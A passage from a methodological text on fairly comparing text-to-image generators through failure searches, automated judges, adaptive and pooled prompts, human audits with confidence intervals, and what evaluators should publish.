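By analogy, replayed prompts probably also disadvantage a generator that shares a text encoder with the one searched.

Running a separate search on each generator removes the home disadvantage, but it estimates only how easily that search finds failures in each one. A generator will look robust if the search suits it badly, for example because gradients work poorly on it. SAGE's lower success rate on DeepFloyd is also uncertain. With 512 runs on each generator, the 7.7-point difference has an interval of about 2 to 14 points, which is probably too narrow because the runs share only 20 objects.

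A search run separately on each generator can rank the generators correctly but distort the differences between them. Liu and colleagues searched for starting noise that produced natural-looking but unrelated pictures. By the judge's verdicts, the search succeeded in 32.0% of runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 41.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 96.5% on GLIDE. Random noise gives the same order, but the failure rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 1.3 times that of version 2.1 in the search and 3.4 times with random noise.

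### Prompts written during the test

A comparison can instead give all the generators the same new prompts. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind FailureAtlas) does this with a system called MT2IE, in which one multimodal language model writes the prompts and scores the images. The model starts with four prompts and makes each one harder four times by adding an object, an attribute or a relation, for a total of 20 prompts.

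MT2IE was used to rank eight generators from 2022 to 2024. With the larger of two judges, it put about 81% of the pairs in the same order as GenEval's full set of 553 prompts. With twenty random GenEval prompts scored by VQAScore, agreement was about 76% and varied more from run to run. But GenEval's ranking comes from its own detector, which has drifted away from human judgement, so matching it doesn't prove that people would agree with MT2IE's ranking.

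A shared set of prompts can become too hard. Between the first and fifth versions, the average prompt grew from 16 words to 47 and the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.04. With 48 prompts, 86% of the scores were 0.1 or lower. Prompts that nearly every generator fails can't be used to tell the generators apart, and they favour the weakest generator by hiding how far behind it is.

MT2IE's adaptive version adjusts the difficulty to each generator. If an image scores below 0.2, the next prompt is half as complex, and if it scores above 0.8, the next prompt gains at least two elements. This kept the share of very low scores at about 30%. But each generator now faces different prompts, and a weak one can score well because its prompts are easy. Chen, Ross and colleagues therefore weight each score sᵢ by the number of words wᵢ in the prompt:

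score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This only partly solves the problem, because the formula divides by the generator's own total number of words. If one generator gets only ten-word prompts and scores 0.6 on them, its weighted score is 0.6. If a second scores 0.9 on a ten-word prompt and then 0.3 on a forty-word one, its weighted score is (9 + 12) / 50 = 0.42. The second generator ranks lower, perhaps only because its high first score led to a harder prompt. In the tests, the weighted scores still put about 78% of pairs in GenEval's order, but the agreement varied about twice as much between runs as with shared prompts. The adaptive version is better suited to finding where each generator starts to fail than to ranking generators.

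A tester can also run an equal search on every generator, pool the prompts and replay them all on each generator. In this invented example, each search contributes 100 prompts, and the table shows how many fail on new seeds.

| Prompts | Fail on generator A | Fail on generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 found on A | 70 | 40 |
| 100 found on B | 30 | 60 |
| All 200 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a search for failures of generator A yields 100 prompts, and a search for failures of generator B yields another 100. Each generator looks worse than the other on the prompts found by searching against it, but the two tie on the pooled set. A third generator would have an unfair advantage on that set unless 100 prompts found by searching against it were added. If the search method suits one generator better than another, pooling does not remove the resulting bias.

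| Method | What it estimates | Which generators it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from one generator | How many of its failures the others share | Those that were not searched |
| Separate searches | How easily this search finds failures | Those that the search suits badly |
| New prompts, shared by all | Average performance on those prompts | The weakest, if the prompts are too hard |
| Prompts adjusted to each generator | Where each one starts to fail | Weak ones, which get easier prompts |
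| Pooled prompts | Failure rate on the combined set | Those that the search suits badly |

None of these methods corrects for a judge that makes different mistakes on different generators. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its successes, the measured failure rate is 60%. With rates of 76% and 16% for the second system, it is 46%. Li and colleagues' counting audit found a judge whose errors differed between generators in this way and reversed a human ranking.

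### A full protocol

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new search beats random search on one generator. The numbers in this example are invented. A prompt counts as a failure if at least 5 of its 25 images are wrong. Each search may test 5,000 prompts, which requires 125,000 images and one judge verdict per image.

1. The team writes down the question, the definition of a failure, both thresholds, the budget and the number of runs before it starts.
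2. The new search tests its 5,000 prompts, and the judge flags 200 of them.
3. The team makes 25 images from each of the 200 with fresh seeds. This time 120 reach the threshold.
4. People check a random 60 of the 120, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They confirm 45.
5. People check a random sample of the prompts that didn't make the final list, to estimate what the search missed.
6. The team repeats all this for random search, and then runs both searches several more times.

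People confirmed 75% of the audited prompts, so the list should contain about 0.75 × 120 = 90 real failures. The 95% Wilson interval for the share is 63% to 84%, which gives 75 to 101 failures. This interval is slightly wider than necessary because people have already checked half the list. It covers only the uncertainty in the audit, and another run of the search could find a different number of failures.

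To estimate how many failures the search missed, the team draws 300 of the 4,880 prompts that didn't make the list and generates 25 new images from each. Because some harmless prompts will reach the threshold by chance, people check a second set of images for any prompt that reaches it. If three prompts fail both times, the estimate is 1% of 4,880, or about 49 missed failures, with an interval of 17 to 141.

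The search therefore caught about 90 of 139 real failures among the prompts it tried, or 65%. Counting only the uncertainty about misses, the share could be anywhere from 39% to 84%. A larger audit would narrow this range but still wouldn't cover failures in prompts that the search never tried.

Random search with the same budget flags 70 prompts. After the retest, 30 remain, and people check all of them and confirm 24. The new search finds nearly four times as many real failures as random search, although the judge originally flagged fewer than three times as many prompts.

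To compare variety, people sort the confirmed failures into kinds without knowing which search found them. The new search's 45 failures fall into 14 kinds, and random search's 24 fall into 12. A longer list tends to contain more kinds, so the team repeatedly draws 24 of the 45 and counts the kinds in each draw. If those draws average nine kinds, the new search finds more failures, but they are less varied than the same number from random search.

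To compare two generators, the team would run the same search on both and pool an equal number of retested prompts from each run. It would then run all the pooled prompts on both generators and have people label the images.

### What to publish

Chouldechova and colleagues note that unfair comparisons are often impossible to repair afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed logs. A reader needs the following to check a result or reuse it:

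- the generator's exact version, settings and filters, with the test dates;
- the definition of a failure, the confidence and failure-rate thresholds, and the rule for a successful run;
- the budget in images, judge calls and other computation, including pilot runs;
- the results of the baselines at the same budget, with every run and not just the best;
- every prompt tried, in order, with its seeds, images and raw judge scores, including the prompts that passed;
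- the number of prompts at each stage, which in the example is 5,000 tried, 200 flagged, 120 retested successfully and 45 of 60 confirmed;
- false alarms and misses for each generator and each search, with the instructions given to annotators and how often they disagreed;
- the number of kinds of failure, and how people sorted them;
- for generators, where the prompts came from, and the results for each source as well as the pooled total.

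Li and colleagues propose publishing the score with a short "verifier selection card" that describes the judge. The card lists the judge's model and version, the wording of the question, any example images, the scoring rule, and how well the judge agrees with people. It also records whether the judge tends to overcount or undercount each object.
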